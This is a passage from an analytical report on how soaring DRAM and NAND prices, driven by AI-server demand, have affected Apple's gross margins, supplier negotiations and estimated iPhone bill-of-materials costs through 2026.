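Apple named two other things that had reduced the effect of memory costs on its margin. In July Cook mentioned "lower costs on certain non-memory components", without saying which. Parekh added "favorable mix", meaning that Apple had sold relatively more of its higher-margin products and services. Neither lowers the price of memory. If the memory in a device costs $15 more and its other parts cost $5 less, the cost of the device rises by only $10, and an outsider who sees only the total will underestimate the increase in the cost of memory.

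Higher retail prices help by raising sales instead of lowering costs. Apple raised Mac and iPad prices at the end of June and iPhone prices in September. The first increase came too late to affect the June quarter much, but it covered almost all of the September quarter, when Macs and iPads brought in $17.0 billion, or 15% of sales. The iPhone, which made up half of sales, had higher prices for only the last weeks of the quarter.

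Apple did not say how much the price increases contributed. As a rough guide, if they had raised the average price of the Macs and iPads sold by 5% without changing the number sold, they would have added about $0.8 billion to both sales and gross profit, and 0.4 percentage points to the total margin. Memory costs would then have reduced the September-quarter margin by 0.4 points more than its decline suggests. Parekh said in November that it was too early to know how buyers were reacting.

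Services can hide much more because they earn about twice the margin of products, so the total margin rises whenever services make up a larger share of sales. Voorhees calculates that services brought in 27.6% of sales in the September quarter but 43.7% of gross profit.

Apple's total margin rose by 1.1 points from the December quarter to the March quarter, even though its product margin fell by 2 points, because higher-margin services made up 28% of sales, up from 21%. Apple sold far fewer devices after the holidays but about the same amount of services. If services had stayed at 21% of sales, the March quarter's total margin would have been about 46.6%, or 1.6 points lower than in the December quarter.

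Memory explains at most part of the 2-point fall in product margin. Apple also has costs that don't vary much with the number of devices it sells, and in a quieter quarter these are spread over fewer devices. But Cook did say that Apple had paid more for memory in March, an increase that didn't show in the total margin.

The share of services stayed close to 28% between the March and September quarters, so it hid less of the fall in the product margin. Services still diluted that fall in the total margin, which dropped by 2.4 points without refunds, while the product margin dropped by about 2.9. Services made the most recent decline look slightly worse than it was for products alone, because their share slipped from 28.1% in the June quarter to 27.6% in the September quarter, which took nearly 0.2 of a point off the total margin. Of the published margins, the product margin is the best guide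 to memory costs once refunds are removed, although Apple does not publish it that way and it also reflects the cost of every other part and every change in retail prices.

### How far to trust the executives

Apple's executives have strong legal reasons not to invent a memory problem. US securities law prohibits companies from misleading investors about important facts, including on earnings calls. In 2024 Apple agreed to pay $490 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit over what Cook said about sales in China on a 2018 earnings call, though it denied wrongdoing.

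The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided the companies label them as forecasts and warn investors what might change. Apple invokes the act in its results release and says that it "assumes no obligation to update" such statements. Parekh's explanation of why the margin fell in the September quarter is about the past, so it lacks the act's protection and deserves more weight than Ternus's expectation that memory prices will keep rising. Phrases such as "hundred-year flood" are too vague to prove false and deserve less weight than either.

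Executives can still choose what to emphasize, and a statement that memory was the "primary" cause could be true while omitting other causes. The memory shortage is a convenient explanation for a falling margin because it affects every device maker and investors are unlikely to blame management for it. It may also make higher retail prices easier for customers to accept.

Apple's past forecasts make its explanation more believable. In July Parekh predicted that the margin would fall by 1.6 points without refunds, and said memory would more than account for the fall. The margin then fell by 1.0 to 1.2 points. Apple also beat its forecast for the March quarter and matched its midpoint for the June quarter. Since April it has correctly predicted the direction of the margin and, if anything, been slightly too pessimistic about the size of the change.

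Apple has not disclosed its total spending on memory, the price it pays per chip or per gigabyte, or the split between DRAM and NAND flash. It has also given no starting figure for "significantly more." Companies can generally keep such details private. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that a company's silence does not violate the main rule against securities fraud unless it makes something the company has said misleading.

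Nobody outside Apple can calculate the increase in memory costs from the margin without knowing the size of the offsets. A net decline of 1.2 points, for example, could mean that memory lowered the margin by 1.5 points and savings and price increases restored 0.3, or that memory lowered it by 4 points and the offsets restored 2.8. At the September quarter's sales, the extra memory cost would be about $1.7 billion in the first case and $4.6 billion in the second, and Apple's statements are consistent with both.

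In July, a Morgan Stanley analyst asked Cook whether Apple was seeking multiyear agreements with suppliers at preset prices, and whether it wanted to protect its profit in dollars or as a percentage of sales. Cook said that Apple considered units, revenue and margin together and followed no formula. He did not answer the question about supply agreements.

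## What memory prices and chipmakers' results show

In the third quarter of 2026, large buyers paid about five times as much for conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM) as they had a year earlier. Market prices are the best outside evidence of what Apple faces when it negotiates. Most of the figures come from two research firms, TrendForce of Taiwan and Counterpoint Research of Hong Kong, which both use calendar quarters.

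### Contract prices since mid-2025

Phone memory was already getting more expensive in mid-2025, partly for a reason unrelated to AI. Memory makers planned to stop producing LPDDR4X, an older type, while many phone processors could not yet use its successor, LPDDR5X. Phone brands rushed to buy the older chips, according to TrendForce's *Tightening of LPDDR4X Supply Drives Up Prices* (2025). Recent iPhones use LPDDR5X, whose price rose only moderately that summer, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q25* (2025).

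Memory prices began rising steeply in the fourth quarter of 2025, and TrendForce repeatedly underestimated the increases. It first expected conventional DRAM prices to rise by 8–13% that quarter, then raised its forecast to 18–23% in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). By late November the forecast was 45–50%, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised the forecast for the first quarter of 2026 from 55–60% to 90–95%. It also forecast an increase of about 90% for LPDDR5X, a record for that type of memory.

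Phone memory prices rose faster than conventional DRAM prices overall in the second quarter of 2026. LPDDR5X, a type of phone memory, rose by 78–83%, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026), while I-Connect007's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) gives 58–63% for conventional DRAM as a whole. The rise in phone memory prices slowed to 8–13% in the third quarter, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026).

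The table also includes TrendForce's estimates of worldwide DRAM revenue. The amounts for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 are calculated from the growth rates in I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* and Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

| Calendar quarter | Conventional DRAM price | Phone DRAM price | World DRAM revenue |
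|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | up | LPDDR5X up moderately | $41.4 billion |
| Fourth, 2025 | up 45–50% | up by more than before | about $53.6 billion |
| First, 2026 | up 90–95% | up about 90% | about $97 billion |
| Second, 2026 | up 58–63% | LPDDR5X up 78–83% | $154.7 billion |
| Third, 2026 | up 13–18% | up 8–13% | $192.6 billion |
| Fourth, 2026 (forecast) | up 10–15% | up by less than in the third | |

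Together, these increases bring the price of conventional DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 to 4.9 to 5.6 times what it was a year earlier. The price of LPDDR5X rises by a factor of 3.7 to 3.9 in the first three quarters of 2026 alone.

Contract prices for NAND flash also rose, by 55–60% in the first quarter of 2026. The increase had slowed to about 13–18% by the third quarter, but Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce forecasts a rise of 15–20% in the fourth, more than for conventional DRAM.

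TrendForce made most of these estimates while buyers and makers were still negotiating, so revenue is a useful check on them. World DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.7 times the $41.4 billion that TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) gave for the same quarter a year earlier.

 Prices must account for nearly all of that growth, because factories cannot multiply their output in a year.

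Counterpoint's figures are consistent with this. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on them, puts global DRAM revenue in the third quarter at nearly $200 billion, up 369% from a year earlier, with shipments up only about 4%. If the 4% is also year-on-year, the average price was 4.5 times as high as a year earlier. Even if shipments had grown by 20%, it would have been 3.9 times as high. Counterpoint's average price of $1.90 per gigabit is about $15 per gigabyte.

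Some published figures are higher. *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, attributes to TrendForce increases in DRAM contract prices of about 80%, 40% and 20% for the last three quarters of 2026. TrendForce had taken these figures from other reports. A 40% rise in the third quarter is hard to reconcile with revenue growth of 24.5%, unless it describes particular contracts and not the whole market.

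### Why Apple's price differs from the average

DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price-reporting business, asks phone brands and memory makers what prices they agreed on. Because the answers are confidential, it publishes only a high, a low and an average, once a quarter for phone memory, according to its *Price Information Center*. Its *FAQ* says contract prices exclude "special deals" with a limited group of strategic customers. Apple is the kind of customer likely to have such a deal, so the average may not include Apple's price.

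Prices also vary by maker. Micron's average selling price rose by about 17% in the fourth quarter of 2025, the smallest rise among the three biggest makers, because it had negotiated its contracts earlier than its Korean rivals. Two buyers of the same mix of chips could have paid quite different prices depending on which maker they bought from and when they signed.

Some evidence suggests that Apple started from a lower price than Chinese phone brands and then faced a steeper rise. The outline of TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 1Q26* lists different prices for US and Chinese phone brands, and additional increases for the US brands to narrow the gap. Apple is by far the largest US phone brand. For example, if Apple had been paying 20% less than a Chinese rival and lost that discount while the rival's price doubled, Apple's price would have risen by 150%.

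Apple's margins suggest that average market prices greatly overstate the cost of the memory in the devices it had sold by September. If Apple used 600 million gigabytes of DRAM in the quarter, enough for 50 million devices with 12 gigabytes each, that memory would have cost about $2.0 billion at Counterpoint's average prices a year earlier and $9.1 billion in 2026. The extra $7.1 billion would have lowered Apple's product margin by more than 8 percentage points. Excluding tariff refunds, that margin fell by only about 0.4 percentage points over the year.

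Cheaper parts, higher retail prices and a different mix of products could have offset some of the increase, but 8 points is a lot to offset. Apple was probably paying less than the average price, using chips it had bought earlier, or both.

### How AI servers make phone memory scarce

Until mid-2025, buyers had more bargaining power than memory makers. Nvidia began negotiating its 2026 supply of HBM in May 2025 and got lower prices than it had paid in 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. In the third quarter, cloud companies installed more AI servers than memory makers had expected. They also began buying more DDR5, the conventional DRAM in servers, and planning their purchases for 2026 and 2027.

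A memory factory turns each silicon wafer into hundreds or thousands of chips. HBM needs more wafer area per gigabyte than conventional DRAM. In March 2024 Micron told investors that HBM3E, then the newest generation, used about three times as many wafers as DDR5 for the same number of bits. Part of the difference is that HBM chips are 35–45% larger than comparable DRAM chips, according to Wccftech's *You Can Blame LPDDR5X For Smartphone Price Increases In 2026*. Makers also lose more chips in production because they have to connect many layers, and one bad layer can spoil a stack.

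Suppose one wafer yields 1,200 working LPDDR chips of 2 gigabytes each. That is 2,400 gigabytes, enough for 200 phones with 12 gigabytes each. If the maker moves the wafer to HBM, the phone industry loses those 2,400 gigabytes and, at Micron's ratio, AI companies gain 800. At that ratio, an AI processor with 288 gigabytes of HBM displaces 864 gigabytes of LPDDR, or the memory of 72 phones. If HBM and LPDDR differed only in chip size, it would displace about 400 gigabytes, or the memory of 34 phones.

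AI servers also compete for LPDDR directly. Each of the 36 general-purpose processors in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack has up to 1.5 terabytes of it, about three times as much as in the previous generation. That adds up to as much as 54 terabytes per rack, enough for 4,500 phones. The rack's 72 AI processors also have 20.7 terabytes of HBM, which at Micron's ratio displaces the memory of about 5,200 phones. On these assumptions, the rack's LPDDR reduces the supply of memory for phones almost as much as its HBM does.

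Makers allocate wafers mainly by profit, and HBM is not always the most profitable choice. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) puts HBM at nearly the same price as conventional DRAM. At $15 per gigabyte for both, the wafer in the example would bring in $36,000 as LPDDR and $12,000 as HBM. In October 2025, TrendForce expected DDR5 to be more profitable than HBM3E in 2026.

Makers still have to deliver the HBM they have promised, and they have reason to keep customers such as Nvidia for the next generation, HBM4, which sells for more. But in 2026 the strongest demand for spare capacity came from ordinary server memory. Counterpoint found that HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter, while revenue from DDR, the type in most servers and PCs, rose by 500% and LPDDR revenue by nearly 400%, so HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell. HBM does take factory capacity from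 phone memory, as is often said, but much of the new demand is for ordinary server memory.

Flash has become scarce in a similar way. Cloud companies bought more solid-state drives for their AI services, and some manufacturers converted flash production lines to more profitable DRAM. Apple therefore faces higher prices for both kinds of chip, although phone makers in general could get flash more easily by the third quarter.

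Phone production was shrinking in late 2026 while memory prices kept rising and makers kept moving capacity to servers, according to TrendForce findings reported in 蘇 (2026), *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*. If higher demand for phones were driving up the price of phone memory, phone production would have been rising too. The combination of falling production and rising prices suggests a loss of supply, which the shift to AI servers would cause.

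### Memory makers' results and AI spending

The makers' sales show the same thing. The table gives TrendForce's estimates of their DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

| Maker | DRAM revenue | Change from second quarter | Share of world revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $72.8 billion | up 19.4% | 37.8% |
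| SK Hynix | $55.3 billion | up 43.4% | 28.7% |
| Micron | $39.8 billion | up 10.4% | 20.6% |

TrendForce attributes SK Hynix's growth to sharp price increases for cloud customers. At Samsung, larger shipments of HBM4 raised the average price. Contract prices rose across the market mainly because North American cloud companies ordered more server memory modules, even after signing multiyear supply agreements. None of these explanations involves strong demand for phones.

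Samsung's remarks are consistent with this. The company said in its 29 October earnings report that strong server demand had raised memory prices across applications while capacity remained tight, according to EconoTimes' *Apple, Samsung Electronics Near Multiyear DRAM Supply Deal* (2026). EconoTimes also reports that Micron forecast revenue of $61.5 billion for September to November 2026. A year earlier, Micron reported revenue of $13.6 billion, then a record, according to Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices* (2025).

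When revenue grows this much with little extra output, most of the increase becomes profit. SK Hynix had an operating margin of 47% in the third quarter of 2025. A company with that margin would reach 87% if its revenue quadrupled and its costs stayed the same. Real costs have risen, so 87% is an upper limit. TechInsights expects the three makers to have about $300 billion left from their DRAM businesses in 2026 after operating costs and investment, about 65% more than in the whole previous decade.

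Spending by cloud companies has grown quickly enough to explain the demand. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will increase their capital spending by 98% in 2026 and that memory will account for 47% of that year's total. For every $100 they spent on equipment and buildings in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026, with $93 going to memory and $105 to everything else.

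Spending is hard to use as evidence because it partly results from the price increases. If memory prices had not risen, the same servers would have cost much less and total spending would have grown more slowly. The 98% figure therefore overstates how much more hardware the companies are getting, but it does show that they are willing to pay prices that phone makers find hard to pass on to customers.

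### Production cuts, stockpiling and a small number of sellers

Memory makers had little spare supply when AI demand rose. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had cut production during the price collapse of 2022 and 2023 and were cautious about expanding again. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) describes low inventories and "strict output control" at the end of 2025. Makers also kept cutting production of older DRAM for televisions and similar devices in 2026, according to DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). These decisions probably made prices rise further and faster, but the earlier cuts came two years before the steepest increases. It is hard to see why prices would have risen so much when they did without the new server demand.

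There are also reports that makers are still holding back supply. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% over two to three quarters. TrendForce, by contrast, expects total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. Both could be right if Han's sources meant the supply left for smaller customers after the large contracts are filled. Such a fall in total output would be very unusual for companies earning record profits on every chip.

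Stockpiling has made the shortage worse. TrendForce estimates that phone makers held an average of 12 to 14 weeks of memory by August 2026. A company that raises its stock from 8 weeks to 13 over half a year has to buy 31 weeks' worth of chips in 26 weeks, or 19% more than it uses. Apple also built up stock, increasing its components inventory nearly fivefold. Once buyers have enough, this extra demand disappears, which helps explain why phone memory prices rose more slowly in the third quarter. Server customers have less reason to stop stockpiling. DRAMeXchange found that even those with enough supply for 2026 were building stocks for 2027.

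The small number of sellers does more to explain why a shortage is so profitable and lasts so long than why this one began. The three largest makers had 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, but they also dominated the market during the slump, when they could not stop prices from falling.

### How Apple lost leverage

Apple has long had strong bargaining power because it buys in huge volumes and can move orders between suppliers. It preferred short contracts, which let it benefit quickly when prices fell. 东方财富网's *业内惊呼“活久见” ！苹果和三星电子或达成长期DRAM供应协议* (2026) describes Apple as the only major technology company without a long-term DRAM agreement with Samsung.

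These habits became weaknesses in a shortage. If Apple buys 600 million gigabytes of DRAM a quarter, it takes only about 5% of the world's supply, and cloud companies are competing to buy whatever it gives up. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Dec. 2025* (2025) reports that when supply ran short in late 2025, memory makers favored customers with a good record on long-term agreements. In early 2026, phone brands accepted suppliers' prices almost without conditions.

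Memory buyers regained some power by summer, when full warehouses let them negotiate prices again, but Apple's advantage may not have lasted. Li (2026), in *Apple reportedly accepts Samsung's 1Q27 memory hike*, writes that Apple agreed to sharply higher prices for the first quarter of 2027. The report appeared on 16 September, ten days before Apple counted its $89.7 billion of manufacturing obligations. Any firm orders Apple had placed at those prices before the count would be part of the $33 billion increase.

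A larger agreement came too late to be included. On 17 November the Korean newspaper Maeil reported that Apple and Samsung were close to a DRAM deal lasting four to five years from the first half of 2027. MacRumors' *Apple Close to Rare Long-Term Memory Deal With Samsung* (2026) says the deal would set a minimum volume but leave prices to be set later, depending on the market. The companies had not signed it. AppleInsider's *Chip shortage forces Apple to sign long-term contract with Samsung* (2026) calls the terms unusually favorable to Samsung.

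Apple's reported terms look worse than what some other buyers have. TrendForce estimates that price ceilings in long-term agreements cover nearly half of all DRAM purchases. Suppose two companies each agree to buy 100 million gigabytes, one at the market price and the other at no less than $12 and no more than $18 per gigabyte. If the market price rises to $25, the first pays $2.5 billion and the second $1.8 billion. If it falls to $10, the first pays $1.0 billion and the second $1.2 billion. Under the reported terms, Apple would be like the first company, paying the full price increase but also keeping the benefit of any fall.

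The reported deal would also be unusual for phone memory. In August, mt.co.kr's *Mobile DRAM prices 'catching breath'* (2026) noted that chipmakers were signing long agreements mainly for server DRAM and HBM, while phone brands still negotiated every quarter. Apple giving up its short contracts suggests it expects the shortage to last, or at least values guaranteed supply more than the freedom to switch.

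Tim Cook suggested in July that the memory market needed more competition. The most obvious candidate is CXMT, a Chinese maker with 9% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint. But buying from CXMT could meet political opposition. The US Defense Department added it to a list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, and in 2022 Apple dropped a plan to buy flash from another Chinese maker, YMTC, after objections in Washington. CXMT also may not be much cheaper, since TrendForce expected it to seek larger price increases than Samsung in the third quarter to catch up with Samsung's prices.

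Taiwan's DRAM makers are growing quickly, but mostly by selling older types of chip that the big three no longer want to make. Nanya, the largest, had revenue of $4.2 billion in the third quarter, about 2% of the market. Apple would need a supplier that can make LPDDR5X in very large quantities, and Counterpoint does not expect the main new factories to start production before 2028.

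## Estimates of the memory cost in each device

In August 2026 TrendForce estimated that the parts in an iPhone 18 Pro would cost about 38% more than those in its predecessor, almost entirely because of memory. Estimates like this apply market prices to the parts in one device. They come closer to Apple's costs than a price index does, but outsiders still have to guess what Apple pays.

### How analysts price a phone

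A bill of materials lists a device's parts and the estimated cost of each. For a phone already on sale, analysts take one apart, identify the chips and their makers, and estimate each part's price. TechInsights' *Apple iPhone 17e Teardown Reveals A19 Processor* describes a report of this kind, in which the processor accounts for 18.49% of the phone's cost. That figure is less precise than its two decimal places suggest, because only Apple and its supplier know the actual price.

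Memory is hard to price because a teardown can show that a phone has 12 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, but not when Apple agreed to buy it or at what discount. That DRAM would cost $120 at $10 per gigabyte and $180 at $15. The $60 difference is about a tenth of TechInsights' estimate of the cost of making an iPhone 17 Pro. One phone may also be a poor sample, because Apple can buy the same type of chip from several makers at different prices.

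Firms also differ in which costs they include in their estimates. 9to5Mac divides the cost of a new device into components, assembly and overhead, and notes that a bill of materials covers only the components. Some published totals also include assembly, so the same memory cost is a smaller percentage of the total.

Another weakness of the main iPhone 18 Pro estimates is that analysts made them before the phone went on sale. JPMorgan, for example, expected Apple to save money by replacing Qualcomm's modem with its own. But TechInsights' *The Apple iPhone Unveiled* lists a Qualcomm X80 modem in its preliminary teardown findings for the iPhone 18 Pro Max, so Apple did not make that saving on every phone.

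### The 38% estimate and its rivals

TrendForce's *iPhone 18 Pro BOM Cost Expected to Surge Nearly 40%* (2026) estimates that memory will make up about 34% of the bill of materials for the 256-gigabyte iPhone 18 Pro in the third quarter of 2026, up from around 10% for the equivalent 2025 model. TrendForce expects the share to exceed 40% in the first half of 2027. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Costing Apple 38% More to Make, TrendForce Estimates* (2026) reports that the display and the processor, previously the two most expensive parts, will each fall below 10% by then.

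TrendForce gives no dollar figures, but the rise in memory costs can be calculated from its percentages. If the parts of the older phone cost 100, memory was 10 and everything else 90. The new phone's parts cost 138, of which memory is 47 and everything else 91. Memory costs 4.7 times as much, while the total for the other parts has barely changed. TrendForce's *Memory Costs Drive Up iPhone 18 Series BOM* (2026), published in September, similarly puts the phone's memory cost "nearly 400% higher" than a year earlier. 9to5Mac wrote that Apple was paying around three times more for memory, probably because memory's share of the total had grown about that much, but the cost grew faster than the share because the total also rose.

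The best dollar figures are TechInsights estimates reported by Nguyen and Winkler in *We Did the Math*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal article. TechInsights estimates that Apple paid $39 for the DRAM in an iPhone 17 Pro and $13 for 256 gigabytes of flash. In the iPhone 18 Pro, these could cost $145 and $51. TechInsights puts all other parts and manufacturing at roughly $530. If that amount stays the same, the iPhone 18 Pro would cost Apple $726 to make.

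JPMorgan was much less pessimistic about 2026. *Apple iPhone 18 Pro said to keep price in check* (Brecher, 2026) reports that the bank expected the cost of the phone's other parts to fall from $449 to $426, and then to $384 in the next model. Digital Trends' *iPhone 18 Pro might not cost a bomb after all* gives the bank's memory costs for each year. The table combines these estimates, with shares and some totals calculated from the published amounts.

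| Estimate | Period | Memory cost | Total cost | Memory's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechInsights, June | iPhone 17 Pro to 18 Pro | $52 to $196 | $582 to $726, up 25% | 9% to 27% |
| JPMorgan, June | 2025 to 2026 | $65 to $114 | $514 to $540, up 5% | 13% to 21% |
| JPMorgan, June | 2025 to 2027 | $65 to $228 | $514 to $612, up 19% | 13% to 37% |
| TrendForce, August | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | up nearly 400% | up about 38% | 10% to 34% |

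JPMorgan's total for 2027 is uncertain. Brecher reports that costs would rise by $26 in 2026 and another $56 in 2027, which would bring the total to $596, not $612.

Most of the gap between TrendForce's and TechInsights' estimates comes from the price of memory. If TechInsights' $52 memory cost had risen to 4.7 times that amount, as in TrendForce's estimate, the phone's total cost would have gone up by 33% instead of 25%. Applying TrendForce's percentages to the $582 phone gives a total of about $803, including $273 of memory. These dollar amounts are rough because TechInsights' total includes manufacturing.

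JPMorgan's $228 for 2027 is between the TechInsights and TrendForce figures for late 2026. The bank seems to have expected a similar increase, but a year later. An average for all of 2026 would also be lower than an autumn price.

Counterpoint Research's *Chipflation* (2026) is closer to TrendForce's estimate. It puts the extra cost at $200–250 for models with 256 or 512 gigabytes of storage, and close to $300 for a 1-terabyte Pro Max. These amounts include parts other than memory. Bai, a Counterpoint analyst, ranks the new processor as the second-largest cause of the increase in the Pro Max and expects the display and some other parts to become cheaper. At TechInsights' prices, 12 gigabytes of DRAM and a terabyte of flash would add about $258, which leaves about $40 of the Pro Max's increase for the net change in all other parts.

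### "Quadrupled" and "up 400%"

News reports described increases in Apple's memory cost both as a quadrupling and as a 400% rise, sometimes for the same estimate. A cost that quadruples has risen by 300%, while a 400% rise makes it five times as high.

The claim of a 400% rise in memory costs spread after the Financial Times' April article *Apple’s next chief John Ternus confronts break from China playbook* cited a JPMorgan analysis in which memory rises from 10% of the iPhone's materials cost to as much as 45% by 2027. 9to5Mac's *John Ternus faces critical decisions on iPhone pricing and US manufacturing* described this as a rise of more than 400% in RAM costs. MacRumors' *iPhone Memory Costs Set to Quadruple by 2027* (2026) reported the same change in share as a fourfold increase in cost.

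Neither description matches the shares. If the other parts cost the same as before, memory would have to cost 7.4 times as much to reach 45% of the total. A fivefold increase would take it only to 36%. A fivefold increase could produce a 45% share if the other parts became about a third cheaper, but JPMorgan itself estimated in June that their cost would fall by only 14%. It also estimated that memory's cost would rise 3.5-fold by 2027, to 37% of the total, so the 45% is best read as an upper limit.

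The quotations from Tim Cook's June interview with The Wall Street Journal in Daring Fireball's *Tim Cook, in Interview With WSJ* (2026) do not include the fourfold claim, although it is often linked to that interview. Cook spoke of "huge increases that are being passed to us", without giving a multiple. iClarified's *Tim Cook Warns Apple Price Increases Are 'Unavoidable'* (2026) includes the claim in a sentence that begins with Cook's remarks. MacDailyNews' *Apple to raise prices due to memory chip crunch* (2026) gives the fourfold rise as market background, and Fortune (2026) does not attribute it to Cook either.

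A likely source of the claim that prices quadrupled is Mike Howard, who follows memory markets at TechInsights. Nguyen and Winkler cite his projection that the prices of the iPhone's DRAM and flash would quadruple from 2025 levels by the fall. Some reports in June described the increase as having already happened.

The claims cover different things. JPMorgan's 45% is memory's share of an iPhone's materials cost in 2027, Howard's fourfold rise is a projected price for autumn 2026, and TrendForce's near-400% is the rise in the memory cost of one iPhone model over the year to the third quarter. Counterpoint's tracker shows average selling prices up 400% for DRAM and more than 300% for flash in the 12 months to August. IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* puts the rise in memory costs at nearly 300% over a year. These figures strongly support market prices four to five times as high in the second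 half of 2026 as in 2025, though none of them comes from Apple's own purchases.

### What a year of memory would cost Apple

Apple's yearly memory bill can be estimated by multiplying the number of devices by the gigabytes in each and the price per gigabyte. Apple does not publish unit sales, so the number of devices must be estimated too. Wccftech's *Apple All Set To Consume 2.4 Exabytes Of LPDDR5 Memory This Year* gives an annual production target of 240 million iPhones, and MacRumors reports that Apple buys memory for roughly 250 million. TechInsights' *Apple Q1 2026* (2026) counted 61.5 million iPhones in the March quarter, or 246 million a year at that rate. Even 240 million may be slightly high, because the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo wrote in August that Apple had cut its 2026 shipment plans, according to MacTrast's *DRAM Shortage Spurs Apple to Cut Back on Its 2026 Hardware Shipments* (2026).

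Counterpoint found that the average iPhone had almost 10 gigabytes of DRAM in December 2025, as MacTech's *Apple's average smartphone DRAM reached almost 10GB in December 2025* (2026) reports. The amount of flash per device and all the iPad and Mac quantities below are assumptions based loosely on the configurations Apple sells.

| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| iPhones per year | 240 million | 250 million |
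| iPads per year | 50 million | 60 million |
| Macs per year | 25 million | 30 million |
| DRAM per iPhone, iPad and Mac | 10, 8 and 16 gigabytes | 10, 10 and 20 gigabytes |
| Flash per iPhone, iPad and Mac | 256, 128 and 512 gigabytes | 384, 256 and 768 gigabytes |
| DRAM price per gigabyte, 2025 | $3.25 | $3.25 |
| DRAM price per gigabyte, late 2026 | $10 | $15 |
| Flash price per gigabyte, 2025 | $0.051 | $0.051 |
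| Flash price per gigabyte, late 2026 | $0.20 | $0.25 |

The 2025 prices are TechInsights' iPhone 17 Pro costs divided by capacity. The low DRAM price for late 2026 comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to Wccftech's *A $180 RAM Bill*, SemiAnalysis put contract prices at around $10 per gigabyte in the spring, triple their early 2025 level. That implies an early 2025 price of around $3.33, very close to TechInsights' figure. Using a spring price for late 2026 is deliberately cautious. The high price is Counterpoint's third-quarter average for all DRAM.

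The low price for flash is TechInsights' $51 for 256 gigabytes. The high price comes from Counterpoint's estimate of more than $250 for a terabyte, reported in MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Max Component Costs Could Rise Nearly $300* (2026).

Apple would need 3.2 billion gigabytes of DRAM and 81 billion of flash a year in the low case, and 3.7 billion and 134 billion in the high case.

| Yearly cost | Low case, 2025 prices | Low case, late-2026 prices | High case, 2025 prices | High case, late-2026 prices |
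|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | $10.4 billion | $32.0 billion | $12.0 billion | $55.5 billion |
| Flash | $4.1 billion | $16.1 billion | $6.9 billion | $33.6 billion |
| Total | $14.5 billion | $48.1 billion | $18.9 billion | $89.1 billion |

The 2025 totals look reasonable at 7% to 9% of Apple's $216 billion of product costs in fiscal 2026. Citi estimated in March 2026 that memory made up roughly 9% of iPhone costs and 15% of iPad and Mac costs, according to the trading site MEXC. Apple's product costs also include watches and headphones, which contain far less memory, so they lower memory's overall share.

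At late-2026 prices, the same chips would cost an extra $34 billion a year in the low case and $70 billion in the high case. The low figure is close to the $33 billion increase in commitments only by coincidence, because it covers a full year of purchases.

### How much of the commitments could be memory

Comparing the two requires an assumption about how far ahead Apple orders. In June, its manufacturing commitments equaled nearly 16 weeks of product costs. If Apple also orders memory 16 weeks ahead, its outstanding memory orders in the low case would be worth $4.5 billion at 2025 prices and $14.8 billion at late-2026 prices. In the high case, their value would rise from $5.8 billion to $27.4 billion.

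Higher memory prices alone could then explain $10 billion to $22 billion of the increase in commitments between September 2025 and September 2026, or roughly one-third to two-thirds. Memory could explain the full $33.5 billion only if Apple had also ordered further ahead, about 41 weeks in the low case or 23 weeks in the high case. Both lead times are possible, since most of the commitments are payable within a year. September orders include chips for the busy holiday quarter, so a 16-week average probably understates memory orders in both years.

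Higher prices explain much less of the increase since June 2026. TrendForce's contract price for phone DRAM rose only 8–13% in the third quarter. Together with the rise in flash prices, that would have added roughly $1 billion to $4 billion to 16 weeks of memory orders. If memory accounts for most of the $32.7 billion added over those three months, Apple must have ordered much further ahead or moved all at once from older, cheaper contracts to market prices. The September report that Apple had accepted sharply higher Samsung prices for early 2027 makes the second explanation plausible, but does not establish how many chips Apple ordered at those prices.

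### Why the effect on margins is smaller

The extra cost in the low case is $8.4 billion a quarter, or 7.3% of Apple's September-quarter sales. In the high case it is $17.6 billion, or 15.3%. Excluding tariff refunds, Apple's gross margin fell by only about 2.4 percentage points, or $2.7 billion, between the March and September quarters.

Timing probably explains much of the difference, since Apple had older, cheaper chips and the iPhone 18 Pro launched late in the quarter. MacTech's *Apple is beefing up inventor to weather memory price increases* (2026) reports Counterpoint's view that Apple was building up its US stock of phones to benefit from memory prices from the first half of the year.

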